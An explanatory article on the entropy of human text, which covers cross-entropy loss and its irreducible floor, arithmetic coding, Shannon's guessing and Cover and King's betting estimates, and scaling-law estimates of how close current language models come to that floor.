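# The entropy of human text and whether a good predictor must reproduce human error

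## Entropy, surprise and the loss that language models are trained on

A language model is a program that reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Developers build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by first training them on this task with an enormous body of mostly human writing. Part of the text stays unpredictable however good the predictions become, because a writer could have gone on in more than one way. The entropy of the text measures how large that part is, and the concept dates back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes that AI developers use a closely related measure of how well a model predicts to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

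People mistype, misremember, repeat popular misconceptions and sometimes lie when they write, and a model that gave such passages zero probability would predict them badly. Whether a perfect predictor of human text must also make human mistakes depends on three things that discussions often confuse: giving a mistake its correct probability, being able to model the person who makes it, and writing it. For example, a program could assign exactly the right probability to a misspelling without ever producing one.

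### Surprisal and entropy

Suppose that only four words ever follow the opening "I'll see you" in a large collection of messages. The probabilities below are made up, and the last word listed is a misspelling.

| Next word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| soon | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.52 |
| later | 0.18 | 2.47 | 0.45 |
| tommorow | 0.02 | 5.64 | 0.11 |
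| Total | 1.00 | | 1.58 |

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave it. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2, and in nats, each about 1.44 bits, if the logarithm is natural. A word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, like the outcome of a coin toss, and a word that was certain has a surprisal of zero. The logarithm is convenient because probabilities multiply along a text, so the surprisal of a whole message is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

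Entropy is the average surprisal when the predictor uses the true probabilities. Here it is 1.58 bits. The misspelling has by far the highest surprisal of the four words but contributes only 0.11 bits to the average, because it is rare. The perplexity of this ideal predictor is 2 to the power 1.58, or 2.99, so its uncertainty is about that of a choice among three equally likely words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe perplexity as a weighted branching factor in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook. In this example, four words can follow the context, but the misspelling has little weight.

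Entropy also depends on what the predictor can see. Suppose all the misspellings come from one writer in ten, who types "tommorow" in a fifth of these messages, and the other nine never do. A predictor with enough earlier messages can tell the two kinds of writer apart. The entropy of the next word is then 1.46 bits for the careful writers and 1.96 bits for the careless one, and the average, weighted by how common each kind is, is 1.51 bits. This average over contexts is the conditional entropy of the next word given the context. It is lower than the 1.58 bits without the earlier messages because those messages carry information about who is writing. Extra context can never raise the conditional entropy.

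*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) defines the entropy rate of texts of a given length as their total entropy divided by that length. For English, length is usually measured in characters, and the entropy rate is the average surprisal per character that remains for an ideal predictor with unlimited context. It can be worked out by hand only for very simple sources. Suppose a writer uses only the four words in the table, picking each one independently with the probabilities shown. The words average 7.26 characters, including a space after each, so the entropy rate is 1.58 / 7.26, or 0.22 bits per character. In real prose, each word may depend on anything that came before, so researchers have to estimate the rate.

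### The loss and its floor

Nobody knows the true probabilities during training. The training program has only the text, in which one word came next. It computes the surprisal from the probability the model gave that word, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that surprisal slightly lower. The average surprisal on real text is the cross-entropy loss, and reducing it is the only goal of this stage, called pretraining.

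Write p for the true probabilities in some context and q for the model's. Real words arrive with frequencies p, while the surprisals come from q, so the expected loss is

Σ p(w) log 1/q(w).

Since 1/q(w) equals 1/p(w) times p(w)/q(w), the logarithm splits the sum in two:

Σ p(w) log 1/q(w) = Σ p(w) log 1/p(w) + Σ p(w) log p(w)/q(w).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of p, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p. The divergence equals the sum of p ln(q/p) with its sign reversed. Because ln x is never more than x − 1, that sum is at most the sum of q minus the sum of p, which is zero, so the divergence can't be negative. It is zero only when q equals p for every word.

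Training changes only q, and the entropy term does not contain q, so training cannot lower the loss below that term. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, average the same identity over all contexts and call the two parts irreducible and reducible loss. This floor is fixed only for a given body of text and a given amount of context. When a predictor has more of the preceding text, p changes, as it did with the two kinds of writer.

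Suppose a model in the toy example slightly underestimates how often people misspell "tomorrow". It assigns "tommorow" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.02, adds the difference to "tomorrow", bringing it to 0.519, and gives the other two words their true probabilities. The surprisal of the misspelling rises from 5.64 to 9.97 bits, while that of the correct spelling falls from 1.00 to 0.95. The loss, which is the average surprisal weighted by the true frequencies, is 1.64 bits. The entropy is still 1.58 bits, so the KL divergence is 0.06 bits, and the perplexity rises from 2.99 to 3.11.

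Overstating the probability of the misspelling also raises the loss. A model that put it at 0.10, taking the difference from "tomorrow", would have a KL divergence of 0.08 bits. The loss is lowest at exactly 2%, as a general result predicts. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves that the true next-word distribution minimises cross-entropy, and adds that limits of data, optimisation and model design keep real models from reaching it. A model that gave the misspelling a probability of zero would have an infinite loss as soon as somebody typed it. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to reserve some probability for mistakes, but the push is weak when the mistake is rare. The optimistic model understated the misspelling's probability twentyfold, and this accounted for less than 4% of its loss.

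The loss alone doesn't show how much of it is the floor set by the entropy of the text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) attributes this entropy to the many choices open to a human writer at each word. It points out that a model's surprisal on a given word is a single number, which doesn't distinguish the inherent part from the part a better model could remove. Separating them takes outside evidence, such as people's own guesses at the word.

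A predictor can also have the right overall rate of error and still be imperfect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues explain the difference through calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that words it gives a probability of 70% appear 70% of the time. A model that ignored the context and always predicted each word at its overall frequency would be calibrated, but it would miss nearly everything that makes text predictable. In the toy example, a predictor that gave "tommorow" 2% for every writer would also be calibrated. Its loss would be 1.58 bits, compared with a floor of 1.51 for a predictor that used the earlier messages. The 0.07-bit difference is the information it misses about which person misspells.

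### Prediction as compression

A good predictor is also a good compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard method, arithmetic coding. It gives each of the four words a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as the word's probability: "tomorrow" runs from 0 to 0.5, "soon" from 0.5 to 0.8, "later" from 0.8 to 0.98, and "tommorow" from 0.98 to 1. Strings of binary digits divide up the same line: 0 stands for the lower half, 1 for the upper half, 10 for the third quarter, and so on. The encoder picks the shortest string whose part of the line lies wholly inside the word's stretch. That is 0 for "tomorrow", a single bit, and 111111 for "tommorow", six bits, which is close to its surprisal of 5.64 bits.

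Each additional word narrows the interval. After "tomorrow", the encoder divides the interval from 0 to 0.5 in the same proportions, so "tomorrow soon" occupies 0.25 to 0.40. The width of the final interval is the product of all the words' probabilities, so the length of the code is close to the sum of their surprisals. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, put the overhead at no more than 2 bits for the whole text, however long it is. A decoder that runs the same model can retrace the divisions and recover every word.

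If the code uses the optimistic model instead of the true probabilities, "tommorow" gets only the last thousandth of the line and takes ten bits. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per word that come from coding with the wrong distribution. Mistakes count because this kind of compression is lossless. The decoder has to restore the text letter for letter, so a program that corrected the spelling would have failed.

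The method works on any data a model can assign probabilities to. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained primarily on text, to compress patches of photographs, and got them down to 43.4% of their original size, where the image format PNG managed 58.5%. (Neither figure counts the size of the program needed for decoding, which for a large model is enormous.)

Turning a compressor into a predictor is less straightforward. The simple method gives each text a probability of 2 to the power of minus its compressed length, so continuations with shorter codes are more likely. Mazor and colleagues proved that a compressor yields an equally good and efficiently computable predictor if it preserves alphabetical order, as arithmetic coding does. Without that condition, the equivalence can fail. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse,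 which much of cryptography relies on), a fast program can compress some texts perfectly even though no fast program can predict them well. The equivalence therefore holds for the way language models compress, but may not hold for every compressor.

### Converting the units

Published losses come in several units. Models work on tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and training software usually reports nats per token. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, gives bits per token. Dividing again by the average number of characters in a token gives bits per character.

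In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token for one model on a set of short stories. That is 2.56 / 0.693 = 3.69 bits per token, or about 0.9 bits per character at four characters per token. The per-character figure depends on the average token length. Zhong and colleagues give a range of three to four characters per token, and at three the same loss would be 1.23 bits per character. In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) counted 4.5 characters per token in Wikipedia articles, using an older tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). At that length the loss would be 0.82 bits per character.

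Perplexity changes even more with the choice of unit. A loss of 2.56 nats per token is a perplexity of about 12.9 per token or, at four characters per token, about 1.9 per character. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cites differing tokenizers and training data as an obstacle to comparing different companies' models by perplexity. One way to avoid the tokenizer problem is to divide the total surprisal by the size of the raw file, as Greene (2026) does in *Compression and Intelligence*. The resulting unit, bits per byte, is nearly the same as bits per character for plain English.

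### Base models, sampling and assistants

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. Given a context, it computes a probability for each word that could come next. To produce text, separate software uses these probabilities to pick a word, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The simplest way to pick is called sampling, which Jurafsky and Martin illustrate with the same line from 0 to 1. The software draws a random number and takes the word whose stretch of the line contains it. With the true probabilities of the toy example, any number above 0.98 produces "tommorow", so the misspelling appears in about one in fifty messages, as often as in the human originals. Software that always took the most likely word would write "tomorrow" every time. The model would be the same in both cases, and so would its loss, because developers measure the loss on text that people wrote.

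The probabilities can be used without sampling. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of someone who types "Their are two midterms". A language model gives "There are" a higher probability than "Their are", so a spelling corrector can compare the two and suggest "There are".

Developers make the assistants that most people use by putting a base model through post-training, which uses examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. Pretraining loss describes the base model and does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Post-training can weaken the link between a model's probabilities and human text. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports a test on OLMo 2, a family of openly available models. Before post-training,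 the models' average loss on pretraining text matched the entropy of their own predictions, as expected of calibrated predictions. After supervised finetuning, the kind of post-training that uses examples, the two still matched on the finetuning examples but not on the pretraining text. An assistant's probabilities are thus no longer a straightforward estimate of what a human writer would put next, and an argument based on pretraining loss applies to the assistant only to the extent that post-training has preserved the base model's predictions.

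## Estimates of the entropy of English from guessing, betting and compression

Researchers estimate the entropy rate of English by measuring how well people and programs predict text. A predictor's average surprisal can't stay below the entropy rate on a long enough sample, so it gives an upper bound, and better predictors give tighter bounds.

### Guessing the next letter

A predictor that assigns equal probability to the 26 letters and the space needs log₂ 27, or 4.76, bits per character. Using letter frequencies lowers this to 4.03 bits, and using the frequencies of three-letter sequences lowers it to about 3.1. There were no tables for longer sequences in 1951, so Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, used people instead, since speakers of a language implicitly know much of its statistics.

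The subject sees the text so far, without punctuation or capitals, and guesses the next character until they get it right. The experimenter records the number of attempts. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight characters took more than five attempts.

For the main experiment Shannon drew 100 passages of 15 characters at random from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. He added a similar test in which the subject knew the preceding 100 characters. The subject could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. Shannon doesn't report how many people took part. The first guess was right 60% of the time with 14 characters of context and 80% of the time with 100.

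Counts of guesses put bounds on the entropy but don't determine it. Suppose a guesser finds 80% of characters on the first attempt, 10% on the second and 10% on the third. Two different texts could produce this record. In one, every character has one candidate with probability 80% and two with probability 10%, and the entropy is 0.92 bits per character. In the other, 70% of the characters are certain and the remaining 30% are equally likely to be any of three letters. The first guess is again right 80% of the time (the certain 70%, plus a third of the rest), but the entropy is only 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits per character.

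Shannon proved that these two cases are the extremes. If qᵢ is the share of characters found on the i-th guess by an ideal guesser, who always names letters in order of their true probability, the entropy F at that context length satisfies

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ Σ qᵢ log₂ 1/qᵢ.

The upper bound holds even if the guesser is bad. An identical twin who made all the same guesses could rebuild the text from the list of guess numbers, so the list contains all the information in the text. The lower bound holds for certain only if the guesser is ideal, because less skilled guessing raises both bounds and could push the lower one above the true entropy.

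With 100 characters of context, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. He was fairly confident of both, because rough calculations suggested that the slack in the lower-bound formula more than made up for imperfect human guessing. He was more worried about sampling error. The measured upper bound rose from 1.7 bits with 13 known characters to 2.1 with 14, even though more context can't make an ideal guesser worse. Scores were also generally poorer for newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

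*Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* narrows the range by having a program play the game. Because the program's probabilities are known exactly, its true score can be compared with the lower and upper bounds implied by its guess counts. The simulation suggests that the true value for natural language lies less than 60% of the way from the lower bound to the upper, in which case Shannon's figures imply an entropy below about 1.0 bits. The program modelled letters but not words, so applying its result to human guessers is an assumption.

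### Betting on the next letter

A guess shows which letter the subject thinks is most likely, but not how confident they are. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, asked their subjects to bet. Twelve Stanford students and professors each spent about five hours betting on 75 characters from another passage of Malone's biography, with the whole book up to that point available to them.

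Before each character, the bettor divides all of their capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the right symbol pays 27 for 1, and the other stakes are lost. If the bettor put a fraction b on the right symbol, their capital is multiplied by 27b, so its base-2 logarithm grows by log₂ 27 minus the surprisal, log₂ 1/b. In the lecture notes *Information Theory*, Tune (2013) gives the entropy estimate as log₂ 27 minus the average growth per character in this logarithm, which is the average surprisal over the passage. A bettor who put 40% on the right symbol every time would multiply their capital by 10.8 at each step, giving an estimate of 1.32 bits per character.

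The winnings indicate a probability because capital grows fastest in the long run when the stakes match the true probabilities. The true distribution minimises cross-entropy for the same reason. A bettor who stakes everything on the favourite goes bankrupt the first time the favourite loses, and one who spreads the money too evenly earns less than they could. The entropy estimate still depends on how people bet, though. They tend to overrate unlikely outcomes when they gamble, which raises the estimate above what their knowledge of English would justify.

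The subjects averaged 1.59 bits per character. The best scored 1.29 and the worst 1.90. Cover and King also combined the bets into a weighted average, which scored 1.25, better than any single subject.

Pooling helps because people make different mistakes. Suppose one bettor puts 0.8 on the right letter and another puts 0.1 on it, and they swap at the next letter. Each averages 1.82 bits per letter. Their pooled bet puts 0.45 on the right letter both times, which gives 1.15 bits per letter. An equal pool can never do worse than its members' average, but it beats its best member only if the others know something the best one doesn't. *On the entropy of the Malay language* (1981) repeated the betting experiment in Malay and again found that a committee could do better than individuals.

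All twelve subjects bet on the same 75 characters, so differences in the text can't explain the gap between the average subject's 1.59 bits and the committee's 1.25. At least 0.34 bits of the average subject's score, or about a fifth, came from that person's own lack of skill, which would be called reducible loss in a language model. The committee's score presumably included some reducible loss too, since there is no evidence that the twelve Stanford subjects together knew everything relevant to the next letter.

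Some sources also give 1.34 bits as the average result of this experiment. That figure comes from averaging the twelve final fortunes rather than the twelve scores. Fortunes grow exponentially, so the best subject's fortune dominates the average, and the figure mostly reflects that subject's score of 1.29 bits. A twelfth of the best fortune alone corresponds to 1.29 + (log₂ 12)/75 = 1.34 bits.

Cover and King's estimate of 1.25 bits also rests on only 75 characters, from one sentence about Thomas Jefferson's musical courtship. Kontoyiannis (1997), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, estimated entropy by measuring, at each point in a text, how many of the next characters repeat an earlier passage. The estimates for five 75-character passages of Jane Austen ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits. With half a million characters from each source, they were 0.92 bits for the King James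 Bible, 1.78 for Austen and 2.12 for James Joyce. These are estimates and not bounds, but differences this large suggest that English has no single entropy rate.

### Models and compressors

Unlike human guessers, programs can predict millions of characters, which removes most of the sampling error. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) trained a model on 583 million words to predict each word from the two before it. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words drawn from 500 documents published in 1961, and measured a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character. This is an upper bound, provided the model's builders made no use of the test text. Even restricting the model to characters that occur in the corpus would have lowered the figure and made it invalid as a bound.

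The bound is loose, and Brown and colleagues called the linguistic idea behind their model "almost moronic". The model used no information about grammar or meaning beyond what three consecutive words contain.

Much of the remaining gap between programs and people came from differences in their prior exposure to text. In *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, Teahan and Cleary (1996) used a compressor called PPM, which predicts each character from counts of what followed the same few characters earlier in the text. With no prior text, it needed 2.40 bits per character on the final chapter of Malone's book. Training it on the rest of the book and Malone's five later volumes on Jefferson, and replacing each common pair of letters with a single symbol, reduced this to 1.49. Adding Jefferson's own writings reduced it to 1.46. On the passage Cover and King had used, the trained program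 scored 1.73 bits, within the range of their individual subjects but far above the committee's score.

All these scores come from finite samples, while the entropy rate is a limit. Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, tried to reach the limit by extrapolation. They compressed longer and longer portions of 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest of them 7.8 gigabytes, and recorded the bits per character r(n) after n characters. They then fitted the curve

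r(n) = exp(A n^(β−1) + h′),

where A, β and h′ are constants chosen to match the data. Since β is less than 1, the first term vanishes as n grows, and r(n) approaches exp(h′). For English the limit was 1.13 bits, and the estimates were about 20% lower than the best compression the program actually achieved.

The result depends on the curve. A simpler one, a power of n plus a constant, gives 1.30 bits for English. It fits the data less well, but no theory of English establishes which curve is right. The result also depends on the compressor, which uses a context of at most 32 characters. When Takahira and colleagues shuffled the order of the sentences in the *Wall Street Journal*, the results for large samples hardly changed, so the compressor made almost no use of connections between sentences. An ideal predictor would use them, so the true rate could be well below 1.13 bits.

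### Hilberg's conjecture

The entropy rate might even be zero. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic scales and found that about a dozen points lay on a roughly straight line, as Dębowski (2011) recounts in *Excess entropy in natural language*. Hilberg conjectured that the total entropy of n characters grows in proportion to the square root of n, however long the text. The conditional entropy of the next character would then fall as one over the square root of the context length. If it were 1 bit after 100 characters, it would be 0.1 bits after 10,000 and 0.01 bits after a million.

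If the entropy rate were zero, long texts would still contain new information, but the total would grow more slowly than the length, so the average per character would approach zero. For a source whose statistics don't change over time, the whole past would then determine the next character. A model's loss would have an entropy floor only because its context is limited. Dębowski calls such determinism an unrealistic assumption, but adds that "we may be wrong".

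The evidence for the conjecture is thin. A square-root law predicts that conditional entropy falls roughly fivefold between the fourth character and the hundredth. Shannon's upper bound halved over that range, from 2.6 to 1.3 bits, and his lower bound fell from 1.7 to 0.6. Ebeling and Pöschel (1994), in *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English*, found that the law gave a reasonable fit to *Moby Dick* and Grimm's *Tales*, but only for sequences of up to 26 characters. Longer sequences hardly ever recur within a book, so counting them is uninformative. Ebeling and Pöschel also assumed that the limiting entropy was small enough to ignore, so their fit can't show that it is zero.

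Takahira and colleagues concluded that the entropy rate is positive because their compression curves levelled off instead of approaching zero. This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a compressor that uses only the previous 32 characters would level off even if longer contexts made English perfectly predictable. Language models with much longer contexts provide a better test.

Typing errors count against a strict version of the conjecture. Suppose a writer hits a wrong key once in a thousand characters, at random and independently of everything earlier. Even given exactly what the writer meant to type, the text would still have 0.011 bits of entropy per character, regardless of how much context was available. The entropy rate can reach zero only if the errors are predictable or somebody has corrected them.

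Dębowski prefers a weaker form of the conjecture, in which the information shared by two neighbouring blocks of text grows as a power of their length. This form allows a positive entropy rate. Longer contexts would keep improving prediction, because texts repeatedly refer to the same large stock of facts, but some randomness would remain.

### Cleaned text and missing errors

Before measuring anything, researchers chose a text and decided which of its characters to keep.

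| Estimate | Bits per character | Kind of figure | Characters kept | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.6 to 1.3 | Bounds from human guesses | 26 letters and space | Edited book |
| Cover and King | 1.25 | Pooled human score | 26 letters and space | Edited book |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.75 | Upper bound from a model | All 95 printable characters | Published documents, no correction reported |
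| Teahan and Cleary | 1.46 | Upper bound from a compressor | 26 letters and space | Edited book, most scanning errors corrected |
| Takahira and colleagues | 1.13 | Extrapolation | Full text | No correction reported |

Reducing a text to 27 symbols makes it easier to predict. Teahan and Cleary found that this improved compression by 10%, so part of the difference between Brown and colleagues' figure and the human scores comes from capitals, digits and punctuation. The conversion also deletes any mistakes in those characters, but it keeps misspellings such as "tommorow", which contains only permitted letters.

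Teahan and Cleary also came across a direct test of how typing errors affect compression. A standard electronic copy of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* contained numerous typographical errors, and a corrected copy compressed 3% better, to 2.24 bits per character, a saving of about 0.07 bits. That figure is for a fairly weak compressor, and a predictor that modelled typists' errors would have needed fewer extra bits to encode them. The errors probably came from whoever prepared the file, not from Hardy.

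Results from Brown and colleagues' model suggest that their corpus contained little misspelling. The model's vocabulary of 293,181 spellings covered 99.09% of the text. For anything else, including most misspelled words, the model treated all 95 characters as equally likely, which takes 6.57 bits per character. Spelling out these unknown words accounted for 0.08 of the 1.75 bits per character, and the most common of them were codes for formulas and special symbols, followed by names such as Khrushchev. The training text included about 80 million words of office correspondence, where typing errors are more likely, but the test documents had all appeared in print.

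Malone's biography, the novels and the newspapers had also passed through editors or publishers, who correct most slips before a text appears. We can therefore learn little from the estimates in the table about how much human error adds to the entropy of ordinary writing. Editing is less effective against systematic errors, since an editor who shares a popular misconception will leave it in. The misconception is then printed in correctly spelled words, and none of these methods separates its surprisal from that of the true sentences around it.

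## Estimates from language models, and how near the floor they stand

Language models can use thousands of characters of context, far more than the 32 available to Takahira and colleagues' compressor, but their average surprisal is still only an upper bound on the entropy. To measure how close a model's surprisal is to the entropy, researchers also need an estimate of the entropy itself, which they usually get by extrapolating from models of different sizes.

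### Surprisal over long contexts

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured how surprisal changes as the context grows. They tested three openly available models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and a fourth with 1.7 billion that they trained themselves. Their main test text was C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They took the first 4,096 tokens of each of 30,000 long pages, or 2,048 for their own model, and averaged the surprisal at each position across pages.

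With 100 characters of context, the averages were within Shannon's bounds of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. They kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000 characters, the three public models gave almost identical results. The fourth model, trained on at most a hundredth as much data, did somewhat worse, but its curve had a similar shape.

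Agreement between models doesn't show that they are near the floor. All four share the same basic design and learned largely from web text, so they could all miss the same regularities. The test also doesn't separate the effect of more context from the effect of position on the page. Each sample began within 100 characters of the top of its page, so a token with 10,000 characters of context was also about 10,000 characters into the page. Later parts of long pages might be easier to predict because, for instance, they contain more lists and standard notices.

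A second measurement, made without a language model, supports the idea that distant text matters. Scheibner and colleagues counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance and computed their mutual information, which is how many bits knowing one character reduces uncertainty about the other. In C4 the mutual information was small, but it fell only as the distance to the power −0.12, so doubling the distance reduced it by about 8%. It was still detectable across thousands of characters. This doesn't prove that distant characters depend on each other directly, because correlations can spread through the text in between.

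Long contexts can help a predictor in two ways. The text may refer back to something specific, such as a name introduced several pages earlier. The context may also gradually reveal the subject, the style or the writer, as the careless speller's earlier messages did. Scheibner and colleagues couldn't tell how much each contributes.

Their curves also leave Hilberg's conjecture open. Its square-root law predicts a tenfold drop in conditional entropy between 100 and 10,000 characters, and the measured decline was much slower. But the curves hadn't flattened, so the entropy could still approach zero eventually or level off just beyond the longest context tested.

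As the context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost fully predictable for the models, forming a separate peak near zero entropy. The rest of the distribution shifted slowly towards lower values, and each effect accounted for about half of the fall in average entropy. When the average is half a bit per character, many characters are therefore nearly certain, and most of the surprisal comes from a smaller number of places where the text could continue in several ways.

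OLMo 2's surprisal was much higher on poems from Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books, than on web pages, and the curve for poems appeared to level off. Distant lines of verse may help little in predicting the next word, or the model may not have learned to use them. When Scheibner and colleagues tracked their own model during training, its predictions with short contexts quickly came close to their final quality, while those with long contexts improved much more slowly. A plateau may therefore mean that a model has seen too little of a genre. The poetry test also stopped at 2,048 tokens, half the length of the web samples.

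### Why some genres are harder to predict

Zhong and colleagues offer a theory of why entropy differs between genres. They start from the idea that texts are hierarchical, as when a story divides into episodes, episodes into events, and events into phrases. To represent each text as a tree, they had a language model split it into at most K coherent chunks, then split each chunk the same way until it reached single tokens or pieces it did not divide further.

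They compared these trees with random ones. To build a random tree, one places K − 1 dividers among the text's tokens, with every arrangement equally likely, and repeats this inside each chunk. The entropy of such a tree grows in proportion to the length of the text, at a rate that depends only on K. The rate rises with K because a larger K allows more ways to divide the text.

For 50 Reddit stories, the chunk sizes matched random trees best at K = 4, for which the theory gives about 2.5 nats per token. Zhong and colleagues measured a loss of 2.56 on their larger set of stories. The best K was 2 for AI-written children's stories, 3 for children's stories written by people and 6 for modern poetry, and the measured losses rose in the same order.

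The numerical match is less impressive than it looks, because the theory counts some differences that are not visible in the text. For example, with K = 4, a chunk of two tokens has ten possible arrangements of the tokens and three dividers. Six of them separate the tokens and four leave them together, so whether the tokens are split has an entropy of 0.67 nats. The theory counts all ten arrangements as distinct, which gives ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The difference comes entirely from the positions of empty chunks.

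Many different stories can also share the same tree. If the tree accounted for 2.5 of the 2.56 nats, almost nothing would remain for the choice of words. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves out vocabulary, grammar and knowledge of the world, and they don't present it as a complete breakdown of the entropy. The ranking of genres is better supported, and it agrees with the high surprisal that Scheibner and colleagues found for poems. The ranking suggests that a floor estimated for one kind of text will not hold for another.

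### Reading the floor from a scaling law

Each better model lowers the upper bound without showing where the improvement will end. Scaling laws are formulas that describe how loss falls as developers increase the size of a model and the amount of training data. A common version is

L(N, D) = E + aN^(−α) + bD^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers choose the other five constants to match the losses of models they have trained. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Researchers therefore read E as the entropy floor.

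Small errors in the measured losses can greatly change the estimate of E. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.68, ignoring the data term. The first step lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, or 60% as much. If every further step lowers it by 60% as much as the one before, the loss approaches 0.50. If the third loss were 0.69 instead, the second step would lower the loss by only 55% as much as the first. The limit would then be about 0.56, so an error of 0.01 in one measurement raises the estimate by almost 0.06.

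Estimates of the floor also differ for the best-known scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to the training runs behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model and obtained a floor of 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published chart, found that the original constants fitted it poorly, and obtained 1.82. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two versions predict nearly the same total loss, 1.94 and 1.97 nats, but the part a better model could remove is 0.25 nats in the first version and 0.16 in the second.

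E also includes any loss that more parameters and data would not remove. If every model in the fit has the same short context or design flaw, the loss it causes stays in E, so the floor of a model family can be higher than the entropy of the text. The extrapolation can also be too low, because losses may not follow the same curve at sizes nobody has tried.

### A floor for recent web text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated a floor for 96 passages of English prose from an August 2026 web crawl. They chose recent pages to reduce the chance that a model had trained on them, although a new page can still quote an old one. They gave each model at most 1,024 tokens and began scoring after the first 64.

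They estimated the floor from 28 groups of similar models in five families, none larger than about 15 billion parameters. Most groups contained copies of one model trained from different random starting points. Averaging the predictions of a group usually lowers the loss, as it did for Cover and King's bettors. They measured this reduction directly and fitted a law for how it shrinks as models get larger. They described the average loss of the models in each group as the sum of the floor, this reduction, and the error that remains after averaging.

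Next they tried a series of candidate floors, using the same floor for all five families each time. For each candidate, they refitted the third part separately in each family and recorded how far the resulting curves were from the measured losses. A floor of 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits, fit the losses best.

To get a range, they kept every floor whose squared error was no more than about 1.26 times the minimum. This cut-off would correspond to 95% confidence if the errors were independent and roughly normal, which the researchers don't assume. The range ran from 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte. Two much larger models outside the fit had already reached losses of 0.340 and 0.334, so the researchers lowered the upper end to 0.334. The resulting range is 0.38 to 0.48 bits per byte.

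The losses behind this cap are below, converted to bits per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested most of the models on C4 passages from a 2019 web crawl.

| Base model | C4 (2019) | Web text (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.692 | 0.570 |
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 0.651 | 0.555 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 0.638 | 0.539 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.621 | 0.527 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.602 | 0.509 |
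| Kimi-K2-Base | Not tested | 0.491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Not tested | 0.481 |

If the central estimate of 0.458 bits is right, about 5% of the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is reducible. The reducible share is 22% at the bottom of the estimate's range and zero at the top, but it is zero only because the top is defined as that model's own loss. The real uncertainty is wider than this range, which doesn't account for the small number of passages or for errors in the law for how much averaging reduces loss.

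The shape of the scaling law is another source of doubt. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared a version in which the whole reducible loss follows one power law with one that adds two separate power laws. Both predicted the losses of models left out of the fit about equally well. Some of these comparisons used an older C4 floor of 0.630 bits per byte. Two models in the table score below it, at 0.621 and 0.602. These models may have seen some of the C4 pages in training, which would make their scores too low, but the example shows that a plausible floor can easily be too high.

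All the models tested on both collections predicted the recent pages better, by 0.09 to 0.12 bits per byte. Memorised training text would have favoured the older pages, so the difference probably comes from the pages themselves. Although both collections are cleaned English web pages, the difference between them is several times larger than the estimated 0.02 bits between the best model and the central floor.

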